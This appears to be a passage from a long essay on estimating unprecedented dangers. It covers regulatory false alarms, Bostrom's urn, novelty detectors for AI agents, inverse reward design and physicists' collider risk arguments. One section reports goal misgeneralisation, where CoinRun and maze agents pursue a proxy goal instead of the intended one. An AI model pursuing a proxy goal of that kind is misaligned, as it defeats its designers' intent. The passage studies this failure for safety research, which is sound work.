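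The agency also argues that regulators could have been warier of CFCs without knowing any ozone chemistry. The chemicals were artificial, lasted for decades and spread around the whole planet, so any problem would take many years to go away. This is a sensible reason to be careful, but it does not show that a problem was likely. Argon lasts indefinitely and has spread everywhere without harming anyone. Persistence affects how bad a mistake would be, but estimating how likely a mistake is requires other evidence.

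### How many alarms are false?

All 14 histories in the 2001 collection are cases of acting too late. The editors had invited industry representatives to submit examples of precautions that proved unnecessary, but received none they considered suitable. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's chapter in the 2013 collection, describes their search for such examples.

They searched the literature and interviewed experts until they had 88 cases that somebody had called over-regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted to reduce the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the risk did not exist. To judge the evidence they turned first to international scientific panels, then to national ones, then to journal articles. Their table sorts the 88 as follows:

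| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| Real risk | 28 | Ozone depletion |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could raise another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three false alarms concerned the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation, and a disease of American corn. Saccharin causes bladder cancer in rats, and the United States required a warning label in 1977. Scientists now generally agree that the mechanism does not apply to humans, which makes the case almost the reverse of thalidomide.

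The swine flu case shows that a precaution can be an untried action. In January 1976, 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a virus related to the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials stopped the programme because of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. It affected between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than 1 in a million others. By the rule of three, a trial would need about 300,000 people without a single case to rule out a risk of 1 in 100,000, far more than any ordinary vaccine trial enrols. The expected epidemic never came. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the disease reappeared, but his committee never properly discussed the idea.

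Hansen and Tickner's count doesn't establish their conclusion that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed dangers, because their definition of a false alarm excludes alarms with unsettled evidence and alarms that governments ignored. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, also objects that they classed many uncertain risks as "real", for example by treating a statistical association as a proven cause or a regulator's deliberately pessimistic assumption as a measured value. He was responding to the paper in which the count first appeared, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort some cases differently, but stand by the overall result.

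Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of a book by Allan Mazur, reports that he examined 31 public controversies about technology from 1948 to 1971 and judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken. His false alarm rate was therefore 42%, compared with about 5% (4 of 88) for Hansen and Tickner. Mazur used a different method, counting warnings whether or not anyone had acted on them, and he judged them a generation later. He also found that warnings from ordinary research at recognised scientific institutions were more likely to be valid than those from government agencies or campaign groups, and that the amount of publicity made no difference.

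Hansen and Tickner also explain their low figure by noting that regulators try hard to avoid false alarms and so rarely act on thin evidence. If that is right, a regulator or agent with a more pessimistic danger prior should expect to raise more false alarms than Hansen and Tickner found.

### What base rate does the record support?

Someone setting a danger prior for a new chemical needs to know what share of new chemicals cause grave harm that nobody flagged. None of the counts above gives that share. Hansen and Tickner tried to find out what share of alleged false alarms really were false alarms, and Mazur tried to find out what share of warnings were true. The histories in this section supply part of the numerator, but they don't show how many chemicals turned out fine.

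The choice of denominator can change the estimated rate of surprises a thousandfold. A European inventory lists about 100,000 chemicals on the market by 1981. Counting CFCs, thalidomide and DES as three surprises among them gives a rate of 1 in 33,000. But CFCs also belong to a much smaller group of synthetic chemicals that last for decades and that industry releases by the hundred thousand tonnes. If that group has 30 members, one surprise among them is a rate of about 3%, and the danger prior for another chemical of the same kind should be nearer to 3% than to 1 in 33,000. The historical record doesn't settle which group is the right one, so choosing it is part of setting the prior.

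The numerator is also incomplete, because some harms are much easier to find than others. Lenz and Herbst could recognise a pattern in so few patients because thalidomide caused a striking and very rare defect, and DES caused a cancer that young women almost never get. About 3% of babies have a serious birth defect. If a drug raised this to 3.5% by making ordinary defects slightly more common, researchers would need to compare roughly 20,000 women who took it with 20,000 who did not to have a good chance of noticing. Such a drug could harm as many children as thalidomide did without anyone finding out.

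The selection of cases can also exaggerate danger. *Late lessons* chose well-known disasters, so a reader who treats them as typical will overestimate the danger of new technologies.

These biases are at least possible to estimate, but it is much harder to extrapolate from survivable harms to unsurvivable ones. Thalidomide had at least 10,000 victims, and a technology with a million times as many would harm everyone alive. That is six steps if each step multiplies the number of victims by ten. If harms become ten times rarer at each step, then for every million technologies as bad as thalidomide there is one that could kill everybody. If they only become half as common at each step, there is one for every 64. The handful of cases near the bottom of the scale fits both assumptions, and there are no cases yet at the top.

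### Bostrom's urn

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares inventing to drawing balls from a giant urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one, and Bostrom's explanation is that "we have just been lucky", not that policy has been careful. People can't put a drawn ball back, because they can't un-invent things.

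His hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball, meaning that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and some people would destroy civilisation if they could. Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade.

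Most of the examples in Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" involve people who knowingly cause harm, such as terrorists in a world where anyone can build a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. The example closest to CFCs is what he calls a Type-0 vulnerability, in which a technology carries a hidden risk and its inventors cause a disaster by accident. He points out that physicists badly miscalculated the yield of a hydrogen bomb in 1954, and could as easily have made such a mistake earlier, when they calculated whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

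The ozone case gives some support to the claim about luck. Farman, who discovered the ozone hole, wrote in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone* that the problem might be ending "by good fortune rather than good judgement". Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel prize with Molina and Rowland, went further in 1995. Bromine destroys ozone almost 100 times as effectively as chlorine, atom for atom. He said that if the industry had based its refrigerants on bromine, the world would have faced a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in all seasons by the 1970s, before anyone knew enough to explain it.

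The general claim that we have just been lucky, though, assumes that black balls are fairly common. People would also have drawn only white and grey balls if the urn held no black ones. If history contains 10,000 important inventions, each an independent draw, and one ball in 1,000 is black, the chance of getting this far was about 1 in 20,000, so a rate that high is hard to believe. If one in 100,000 is black, the chance was about 90%, and the record is barely evidence against that rate. The next 10,000 inventions would then still carry a risk of about 10%. *Drawing blanks and winning* (Engler and Fischer, 2024) tries to quantify the danger within Bostrom's picture, but any such estimate has to assume that future draws resemble past ones. Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question and says only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

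The urn metaphor leaves out that inventors can often tell something about a ball's colour before they draw it. Drug companies, for instance, discard most candidate molecules based on earlier tests. A ball's colour may also depend on earlier draws, since a virus that would devastate a world without vaccines might be manageable in a world with them. Bostrom allows for this by saying that one invention can open a vulnerability and another can close it. The order of inventions therefore matters, which a simple count of black balls does not capture.

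Bostrom's remedies have attracted more opposition than his urn metaphor. He argues that only very effective policing, probably with constant surveillance, and strong global governance would protect the world against black balls in general. He concedes that both could help a tyrant and does not say whether they would be worth it overall. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* accepts for the sake of argument that the urn contains black balls, but still argues that worldwide surveillance would not help. Bostrom's own definition of a Type-0 disaster supports that conclusion for hidden risks, because in such a disaster even perfectly coordinated decision-makers would go ahead, believing that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. A world government monitoring every laboratory in 1930 would have approved Midgley's gas after watching him blow out the candle.

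## Recognising that an action has no precedent

A danger prior protects an agent only if the agent recognises when an action has no precedent. This is hard because every situation is new in some respect. Boiling a kettle today differs from boiling it yesterday, if only in the date, and an agent that stopped at every such difference could never act. It needs a test for which differences matter. Researchers have measured novelty by a case's distance from earlier cases, its statistical rarity, and the length of the shortest rule that singles it out.

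### Distance from earlier cases

An engineer can describe each situation by a few numbers and measure the distance to the nearest earlier case. If the distance exceeds some limit, the agent treats the situation as new. Plaut and colleagues rely on such a distance to prove a guarantee for agents that ask for help.

The result depends on which numbers the engineer chooses. Suppose a prescribing agent in 1958 had described its patients by age, weight and dose. A pregnant woman of 28 would have looked almost identical to hundreds of people who had taken thalidomide without obvious harm. Including pregnancy would have set her apart, but someone would have had to think of including it. Including everything doesn't help either, because with enough details every patient looks unlike every other.

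Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* gives the example of spots on an X-ray. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot normally carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good description would have to place the two far apart. Near misses pose the same problem, since two cars that pass within inches of each other are in almost the same positions as two cars that collide.

A metric that separated all such pairs would already contain considerable knowledge about what is dangerous, so whoever supplies the metric also supplies part of the danger prior. Plaut replies that the agent doesn't need the metric itself, only some way of telling that a situation is unfamiliar. He leaves open whether the standard statistical methods can do this.

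### Statistical detectors

Those methods learn from the record what normal inputs look like. An input is *out of distribution* if it comes from a different process than the one that produced the training data. One common detector, Deep SVDD, trains a neural network to map familiar inputs into a small sphere and flags anything that lands outside it as unusual. Other detectors use the agent's confidence, for example by raising an alarm when even its most likely action has a low probability.

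Engineers have to choose how unusual an input must be to trigger an alarm. Suppose they set the threshold so that 1% of familiar cases trigger one, and the agent makes 10,000 decisions a day, of which one is unprecedented. Even if the detector catches 90% of unprecedented cases, it raises about 100 false alarms a day, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real. A human who receives them will soon stop reading them carefully. Raising the threshold reduces the number of alarms, but the detector then misses more unprecedented cases.

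### The shortest rule that halts now

The *stopping complexity* of a moment is the length in bits of the shortest program that reads the agent's history from the beginning, one step at a time, and halts at exactly that moment. Ebtekar and Cohen use it to measure novelty, with a shorter program meaning a more novel moment. For example, "halt the first time the temperature passes 500 °C" is a short program. On an uneventful day, the shortest program may be little shorter than "halt at step 7,318,204", and that number alone takes 23 bits to write.

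If an event has happened before, the program must also specify which occurrence to halt at. Each doubling of the number of occurrences adds roughly one bit, so an event becomes familiar gradually. Stopping complexity also limits how often an agent can encounter novel situations. A program halts at most once in any history, so at most 1,024 moments can have a stopping complexity of 10 bits or less, however long the agent runs.

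The rule can refer to anything in the history, including totals, sequences and combinations. This makes stopping complexity much broader than a comparison of single inputs, but it also causes false alarms. Step 1,048,576 has a short description, 2^20, so it looks novel even if nothing happens. A harm can also escape notice if it takes a long program to describe using the data the agent records. "The patient is pregnant" is a short rule if the agent stores that fact, but may be a very long one if the agent has only photographs.

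No program can calculate stopping complexity exactly. Ebtekar and Cohen describe a version that considers only events a program can check quickly, but say the resulting algorithm would still be very slow.

### Three tests at one well

Suppose an agent pumps waste water into a deep well in hourly loads. Its log covers 100,000 loads, of which 49,000 were 100 tonnes, 49,000 were 300 tonnes and 2,000 were 500 tonnes. The last nine loads were all 300 tonnes. Runs of nine 300-tonne loads are common and are often followed by a 500-tonne load, but there has never been a run of ten.

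The agent is considering three sizes for the next load. The distance test raises an alarm if no earlier load was within 50 tonnes. The statistical test fits a bell curve to the log, with a mean of 206 tonnes and a standard deviation of about 108. It raises an alarm if the load is more than 2.5 standard deviations from the mean. The stopping test raises an alarm if a rule of fewer than 25 bits halts at this load. This example assumes that each condition below takes 20 bits to write and that no shorter rule would do.

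| Next load | Distance to nearest earlier load | Distance from the mean | Shortest rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tonnes | 100 tonnes (**alarm**) | 0.1 standard deviations | First load between 150 and 250 tonnes, 20 bits (**alarm**) |
| 500 tonnes | 0 tonnes | 2.7 standard deviations (**alarm**) | 2,001st load above 400 tonnes, 31 bits |
| 300 tonnes | 0 tonnes | 0.9 standard deviations | First run of ten 300-tonne loads, 20 bits (**alarm**) |

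The bell curve does not flag the load of 200 tonnes as unusual because it lies between two clusters, close to the average, where there are almost no real loads. A better statistical model would flag it. But if the pressure underground falls only when a load is smaller now and then, the dangerous choice is another 300 tonnes, and no test that checks one load at a time can detect that.

CFCs also did their damage by accumulating. Each aerosol can released about as much gas as the one before, so a detector that compared cans would not have flagged the billionth. A rule about total production could have raised an alarm, but it would also have raised one at a thousand, ten thousand and a hundred thousand tonnes. People might have learned to ignore the alarms by the time the total mattered.

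### The coin that moved

A small change to an agent's environment can reveal that it learned the wrong goal. In the video game CoinRun, an agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin, which is always at the far right during training. When researchers move the coin, the agent jumps past it and carries on to the right-hand wall. "Get the coin" and "go right" fitted the training equally well, and the agent learned to go right. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*.

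*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the same failure in a maze, where an agent trained to find cheese in the upper right corner went to that corner even after the cheese was moved. In another version, researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, which left open whether colour or shape mattered. When they then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those where the red line was in the way.

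More varied training can prevent the error. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to pursue coins anywhere. But designers will vary the coin's position only if they have already thought that it might move.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let the CoinRun agent ask for help instead. The mentor was a second agent trained on levels with the coin in random places. To decide when to ask, they compared five confidence measures and two versions of Deep SVDD, each on 1,000 levels. All seven did better than never asking. However, asking at random moments did better than any of the confidence measures and about as well as Deep SVDD.

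The confidence-based agents mostly asked for help at the right-hand wall, after they had passed the coin. To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two more systems to decide when to ask, directly on the test levels. The first used the screen image, and it asked in 11.4% of the steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The second used only the original agent's internal features. It asked more often when the coin was absent, usually near ledges, where a well-chosen jump tended to help. Trinh and colleagues concluded that the internal features did not represent the coin at all. If so, no detector relying on those features could have shown that the coin had moved.

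Plaut describes a follow-up experiment by Czempin and colleagues (2026) in which the mentor kept control for the rest of the level once the agent had asked. Deep SVDD and ensembles, which compare several networks, did no better than tossing a coin at the start of each level. One of the two best methods was a simple confidence measure. The other, called "Heuristic", gave the agent a fixed chance of asking at every step. In effect, the agent asks when it has gone a long time without success. If the chance is 1%, an agent that finishes in 50 steps has a 39% chance of having asked, while one still wandering after 500 steps has almost certainly asked.

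That works in CoinRun because reaching the wall does no harm. Plaut suggests changing the game so that the agent dies if it achieves the wrong goal. A rule triggered by signs of failure would then often act too late, as with any trap.

CoinRun is only one game, but *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 ways of deciding when to hand over control in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and a simulated robot arm. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking for help at random was again hard to beat. Confidence measures clearly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19. The mentors were programs, so the results do not show how well the methods would work with tired or distracted people.

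Like Trinh's group, Danesh and colleagues also trained systems directly on the test conditions, and these systems did substantially better in 10 environments. An agent could therefore make better decisions about when to ask, but it could learn to do so only from experience of the new conditions, which an agent facing a trap does not have.

### Language models

Outsiders usually can't compare a new situation with a language model's training data, because most developers don't publish it. Researchers tend to study the model's uncertainty instead. Plaut and two co-authors tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions and found that the probabilities chat models assigned to their answers didn't match how often those answers were right. Even so, the probabilities were higher on average for right answers than for wrong ones, and they separated the two better in more capable models.

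A model's uncertainty is still an imperfect measure of how novel a situation is. The model can be unsure about a familiar exam question, or confident in a situation nobody has encountered. The CoinRun agent, for example, was confident when it jumped past the coin.

Plaut also describes a 2025 experiment in which Bonagiri and colleagues gave 12 language models 144 simulated tasks that required tools. They told the models to quit a task if they could not rule out negative consequences or did not know enough to judge them. On a scale from 0 to 3, safety scores rose by an average of 0.40 and helpfulness fell by 0.03. Another language model gave the scores, and the researchers had not yet checked whether a general safety warning would have worked as well.

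The result suggests that current models can recognise many risky situations when asked to. But a risky action need not be novel. Models are trained on many accounts of people who regretted deleting a customer's files, for example. The experiment doesn't show whether the same models would be cautious about an action whose dangers nobody has described.

### Terrain the designer never considered

All these tests compare a situation with the agent's own record. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead compares it with the environments the designer had in mind. It treats the reward she wrote down as evidence about what she wants, and assumes she chose it because it produced good behaviour in those environments.

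The main example is a robot crossing a landscape. Suppose its designer pictures only dirt and grass, and writes a reward of −1 for each square of dirt and −3 for each square of grass. She never thinks of lava, so lava scores 0 by default. A robot that takes the reward literally will go out of its way to walk on lava.

A robot using inverse reward design estimates how likely its designer would have been to write this reward under each hypothesis about what she wants. If she liked grass, the reward would have made the robot avoid something she valued, so she would probably have written a different one. The robot therefore becomes fairly sure that she dislikes grass. But the landscapes she pictured contained no lava, so the robot would have behaved the same way in them whatever she thinks of lava. By Bayes' rule, its beliefs about lava do not change.

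Suppose the robot started by giving equal probability to true scores of 0, −1 and −100 for each square of lava. A shortcut crosses two squares of lava, and the way round crosses eight of dirt. The shortcut has an expected score of about −67, against −8 for the detour, so the robot walks round. If the robot had started with 0, −1 and −2 instead, the shortcut would score −2 on average and −4 at worst, and the robot would cross. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made their robot plan for the worse possibilities, but it would still cross here, because even −4 is better than −8. Their method can detect that the designer's instructions don't cover lava, but the robot's estimate of how dangerous lava might be still has to come from the danger prior.

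The robot must also be able to tell lava from dirt. If its sensors record only whether the ground is flat, it will treat lava as familiar terrain, much as the CoinRun agent ran past the coin. If it can detect unfamiliar terrain, it will be as wary of a harmless carpet as of lava, since the designer pictured neither.

An agent also needs to know which environments and consequences the designer considered. Midgley expected his refrigerant to leak, and his demonstration addressed what would happen when it did. An agent that treated leaks as covered by his tests would have been right that a leak in a kitchen was safe, but it would have missed the damage the gas did to the ozone layer.

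## Estimating danger from theory before the first trial

An agent that recognises an action as unprecedented can still use theory to work out some of the dangers, as engineers do for a bridge longer than any yet built. Physicists have done this several times for disasters that would have ended life on Earth. Their calculations are unusually useful examples of danger priors because the physicists wrote them down and other people checked them.

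### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

During the Second World War, physicists planning the first atomic bomb asked whether it might ignite the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen. If a bomb made the air hot enough, nitrogen nuclei would collide so hard that they fused and released energy. That energy might heat the neighbouring air until its nitrogen fused too, and so on around the planet.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller argued that a nuclear bomb would not ignite the atmosphere in a secret Los Alamos report of August 1946. Five bombs had exploded by then, and the wartime reasoning may have differed in its details. They compared the energy that hot air gains from fusion with the energy it loses as radiation from fast-moving electrons. The reaction dies out if the losses exceed the gains, and they called the ratio of losses to gains the *safety factor*.

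Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists deliberately overestimated the danger. They assumed, for example, that two nuclei fused whenever they touched. Even then, energy losses exceeded energy gains at every temperature, but the safety factor shrank as the air got hotter, to about 1.6 at just over 100 billion degrees.

No bomb could have produced that temperature in enough air. The reaction could sustain itself only in a ball of air more than 50 metres in radius. Heating that much air to the required temperature would take the complete fission of about 1,500 tonnes of bomb material, and the Nagasaki bomb fissioned about 1 kg. In a ball that large, the radiation would also collide with electrons on its way out and carry off more of their energy, which would raise the safety factor again.

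The report still left open a "distant" possibility that the air might burn in some less simple way. It concluded that the complexity of the argument and the lack of good experiments made further work "highly desirable". In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood calculated that igniting the oceans would require a bomb with a yield of 20 million megatons and water with about 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as it has.

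The only probability on record for a nuclear bomb igniting the atmosphere comes from the physicist Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project. He called that outcome "the ultimate catastrophe", according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. In an interview published in 1959, he reportedly said that he would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced that number. Kent asked Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos. Bethe thought Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

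Turning a safety factor of 1.6 into a probability requires judging how likely the calculation is to be wrong by that much. Two physicists could agree on every line of the report and still differ a thousandfold in their estimates of that likelihood.

### A reaction nobody counted

Eight years later, the same laboratory made a calculation that was wrong by more than that. In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb in the Marshall Islands. Its designers had forecast a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, *Probing the Improbable*, 2008). Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

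The fuel contained lithium-6 and lithium-7. The designers knew that lithium-6 produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, when a neutron hits it. They treated lithium-7 as inert, but very fast neutrons split it, which also produces tritium. Ord and colleagues describe the mistake as a failure of the model, because the designers understood the physics but left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy.

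The yield was almost twice the top of the forecast range. If Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had underestimated the energy from fusion by the same proportion, their safety factor of 1.6 would have disappeared. The comparison is a little unfair to the three physicists, because they had assumed the highest plausible reactivity for nitrogen, whereas the Bravo team was trying to predict the most likely yield. If the Bravo team had assumed the highest plausible reactivity for lithium-7, they would have seen the danger.

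Exaggerating in this way guards against wrong numbers but not against leaving a process off the list. The list for air was short, which made an omission less likely. Besides nitrogen, the 1946 report considered oxygen, argon and the hydrogen in clouds of steam, and found them less dangerous.

### What the Moon can show

Another way to guard against omissions is to find a place where the experiment has already happened naturally, because the outcome there reflects every process, including those no physicist has thought of. This made one argument about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) appealing. RHIC, at Brookhaven National Laboratory, was built to smash gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light.

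In 1999 some people worried that RHIC might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek tried to reassure them, but his reply also mentioned a different disaster. Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, reports that the press took up this second scenario even though Wilczek had called it "not plausible". *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that advances in string theory later undermined the assumptions behind Wilczek's reasons for dismissing black holes.

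The disaster he mentioned involves *strangelets*, hypothetical lumps of matter containing strange quarks as well as the two kinds of quark in ordinary nuclei. A stable, negatively charged strangelet would attract and absorb nuclei, growing until it consumed the Earth. Brookhaven asked Wilczek and three colleagues, including Jaffe and Busza, to review the dangers. Their paper, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, argues that a strangelet disaster requires four conditions, each unlikely. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it would have to survive long enough, the collider would have to be able to make one, and the stable form would have to be negatively charged.

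Jaffe and colleagues also considered whether space itself could fall into a lower-energy state. If so, a violent enough collision could start a change that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. But cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have already produced about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions between iron nuclei in the part of the universe whose effects would have reached us by now. RHIC was expected to produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, so they put the risk below 2 × 10⁻³⁶, or 2 × 10⁻²⁶ using the rarer cosmic-ray collisions between nuclei as heavy as gold.

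The safety argument about strangelets used the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it. Iron nuclei from space have struck iron nuclei on its surface about 10²⁸ times without destroying it. By the rule of three, the risk per collision is below 3 × 10⁻²⁸, which would put the risk from ten years of RHIC below 6 × 10⁻¹⁷.

But these collisions were of a different kind from RHIC's. Cosmic-ray nuclei as heavy as gold are about 100,000 times rarer than iron, and on the review's assumptions, requiring RHIC's energy as well cuts the count by a further factor of about 400,000. That leaves about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ collisions on the Moon and raises the limit to about 2 in a million. Even these collisions don't fully match RHIC's, because a cosmic ray hits a stationary target. Any strangelet it makes moves fast and may break up before it stops, whereas one made in RHIC's head-on collisions could be almost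 at rest.

The physicists Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz therefore looked at cosmic rays that collide head-on in deep space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would drift into the clouds that form stars, and each would eventually convert a star into strange matter in an explosion resembling a supernova. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years. The physicists used this rate to derive an upper limit of 2 × 10⁻⁸ on the chance that ten years of RHIC would quickly destroy the Earth.

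This argument also has a loophole. A strangelet that decayed after, say, a second would vanish long before it reached a star, but could still do damage on Long Island. Jaffe and colleagues replied that someone who makes unusual enough assumptions can escape any limit, and that doing so does not make a disaster more likely. They considered the theoretical arguments sufficient on their own.

### How small is small enough?

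Kent objects to how the physicists described their risk limits. With 6 billion people alive, a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁸ on the probability of destroying the Earth allows an expected 120 deaths. The weakest limit in the Brookhaven review, 10⁻⁵, allows 60,000. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz wrote that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, but their limit of 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year is consistent with a 63% chance of destroying the Earth in that time.

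The first version of the Brookhaven review said that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". Its authors removed such remarks after Kent criticised them. As Kent understood it, the government had by then approved the experiments partly on the basis of the first version. Brookhaven's website still directed readers to that version in April 2003.

Kent argues that society should agree on an acceptable risk before anyone proposes an experiment, with advice from people who have no stake in it. He estimates that, to be consistent with existing policy on radiation hazards, the risk of global catastrophe must be no higher than about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, even if future generations count for nothing. The upper limit on the risk inferred from supernovae is 2 million times higher than that.

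He also stresses that these figures are upper limits, and the true risk could be far lower or zero. The collider may therefore have met his standard, but the evidence from cosmic rays could not show that it did. The case for safety then depended on the theoretical arguments, and neither group had quantified how far to trust them.

In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) objected that survivorship bias could distort the evidence from cosmic rays. To avoid this bias, they used the date when the Earth formed. If disasters regularly wiped out whole regions of space, most observers would live on planets that had formed early. The Earth formed about 9 billion years after the Big Bang, which suggests that such disasters are rare. They concluded that accelerators carry a risk of less than 10⁻¹² a year.

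*Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* claims that Tegmark and Bostrom's reasoning contains a fundamental error. The reasoning works for a collapse of space, which would destroy a region before or after planets formed there, but a strangelet can destroy only a planet that already exists. If strangelets destroyed half of all planets before observers could evolve, they would destroy half of the early ones and half of the late ones, so the Earth's late formation would not be evidence of how often strangelets destroy planets.

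### When the argument itself is wrong

Ord and colleagues point out that RHIC had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed the gap in its safety case. They propose a formula that takes such gaps into account. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

where P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. A safety report supplies only P(X|A).

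Suppose a report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion. A reader finds the argument solid and gives it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. Even if it is flawed, the reader thinks the disaster has only a one-in-a-thousand chance. The case where the argument is sound adds 0.999 × 10⁻⁹, or about 10⁻⁹, to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed adds 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the risk in the report.

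| Risk if the argument is sound | Chance it is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 10⁻⁴⁰ | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | about 2 in a billion |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 10 |

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano gave the figure of 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk as an upper limit on the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), RHIC's more powerful successor near Geneva. In the table, the extra 31 zeros make almost no difference to the total.

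The chance that an argument is flawed may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The argument from supernovae has about 30 steps, and if each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument is 0.3%. Errors can be in the calculation, in the model, as with Castle Bravo, or in the theory, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it from within.

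The risk if the argument is flawed matters just as much but is much harder to estimate. Changing it from one in a thousand to one in a million, as in the third row, removes almost all of the increase. A physicist could reasonably favour a very low value, because most flawed arguments for safety still reach a true conclusion. Ord and colleagues would want a substantive reason for that value. They show that if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and its safety case has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They say we have "very little idea" what that risk is. It is the danger prior restricted to cases where theory fails.

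Ord and colleagues argue that the formula does not forbid everyday actions such as dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove them safe. With no plausible way for a pencil to destroy the world, *not* dropping it is just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel. This argument helps less with a new kind of collision or organism, where we can at least describe how the action could cause harm but not how holding back could.

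A second argument helps if it doesn't share the first one's assumptions. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. Mangano and Steven Giddings took this approach in a 2008 study. They argued that any black holes made at the LHC would evaporate at once. If the black holes did not evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge, in which case the Earth would already have stopped similar ones made by cosmic rays. And if they were both stable and neutral, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

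A team assigned to attack the safety case can also find flaws in it. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* recommends such a team because physicists normally dismiss an idea with a 1% chance of being right, which is dangerous when the idea is that the world might end.

### Mirror life

Biologists have recently used theory to identify a danger at least ten years before anyone could create it. Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. Life uses only one form of each main type, with left-handed building blocks for proteins and right-handed ones for DNA. A *mirror bacterium* would have all of these molecules reversed. None exists, and the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* says that making one isn't yet technically feasible.

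In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that mirror bacteria could be dangerous because they would interact so little with ordinary life (Adamala, Agashe et al., 2024). Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so if our bodies barely interact with a mirror bacterium, they may also fail to fight it. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also fail to control it. According to *Biological risk from the mirror world*, most scientists who had thought about mirror life had started from much the same premise and assumed it would be harmless.

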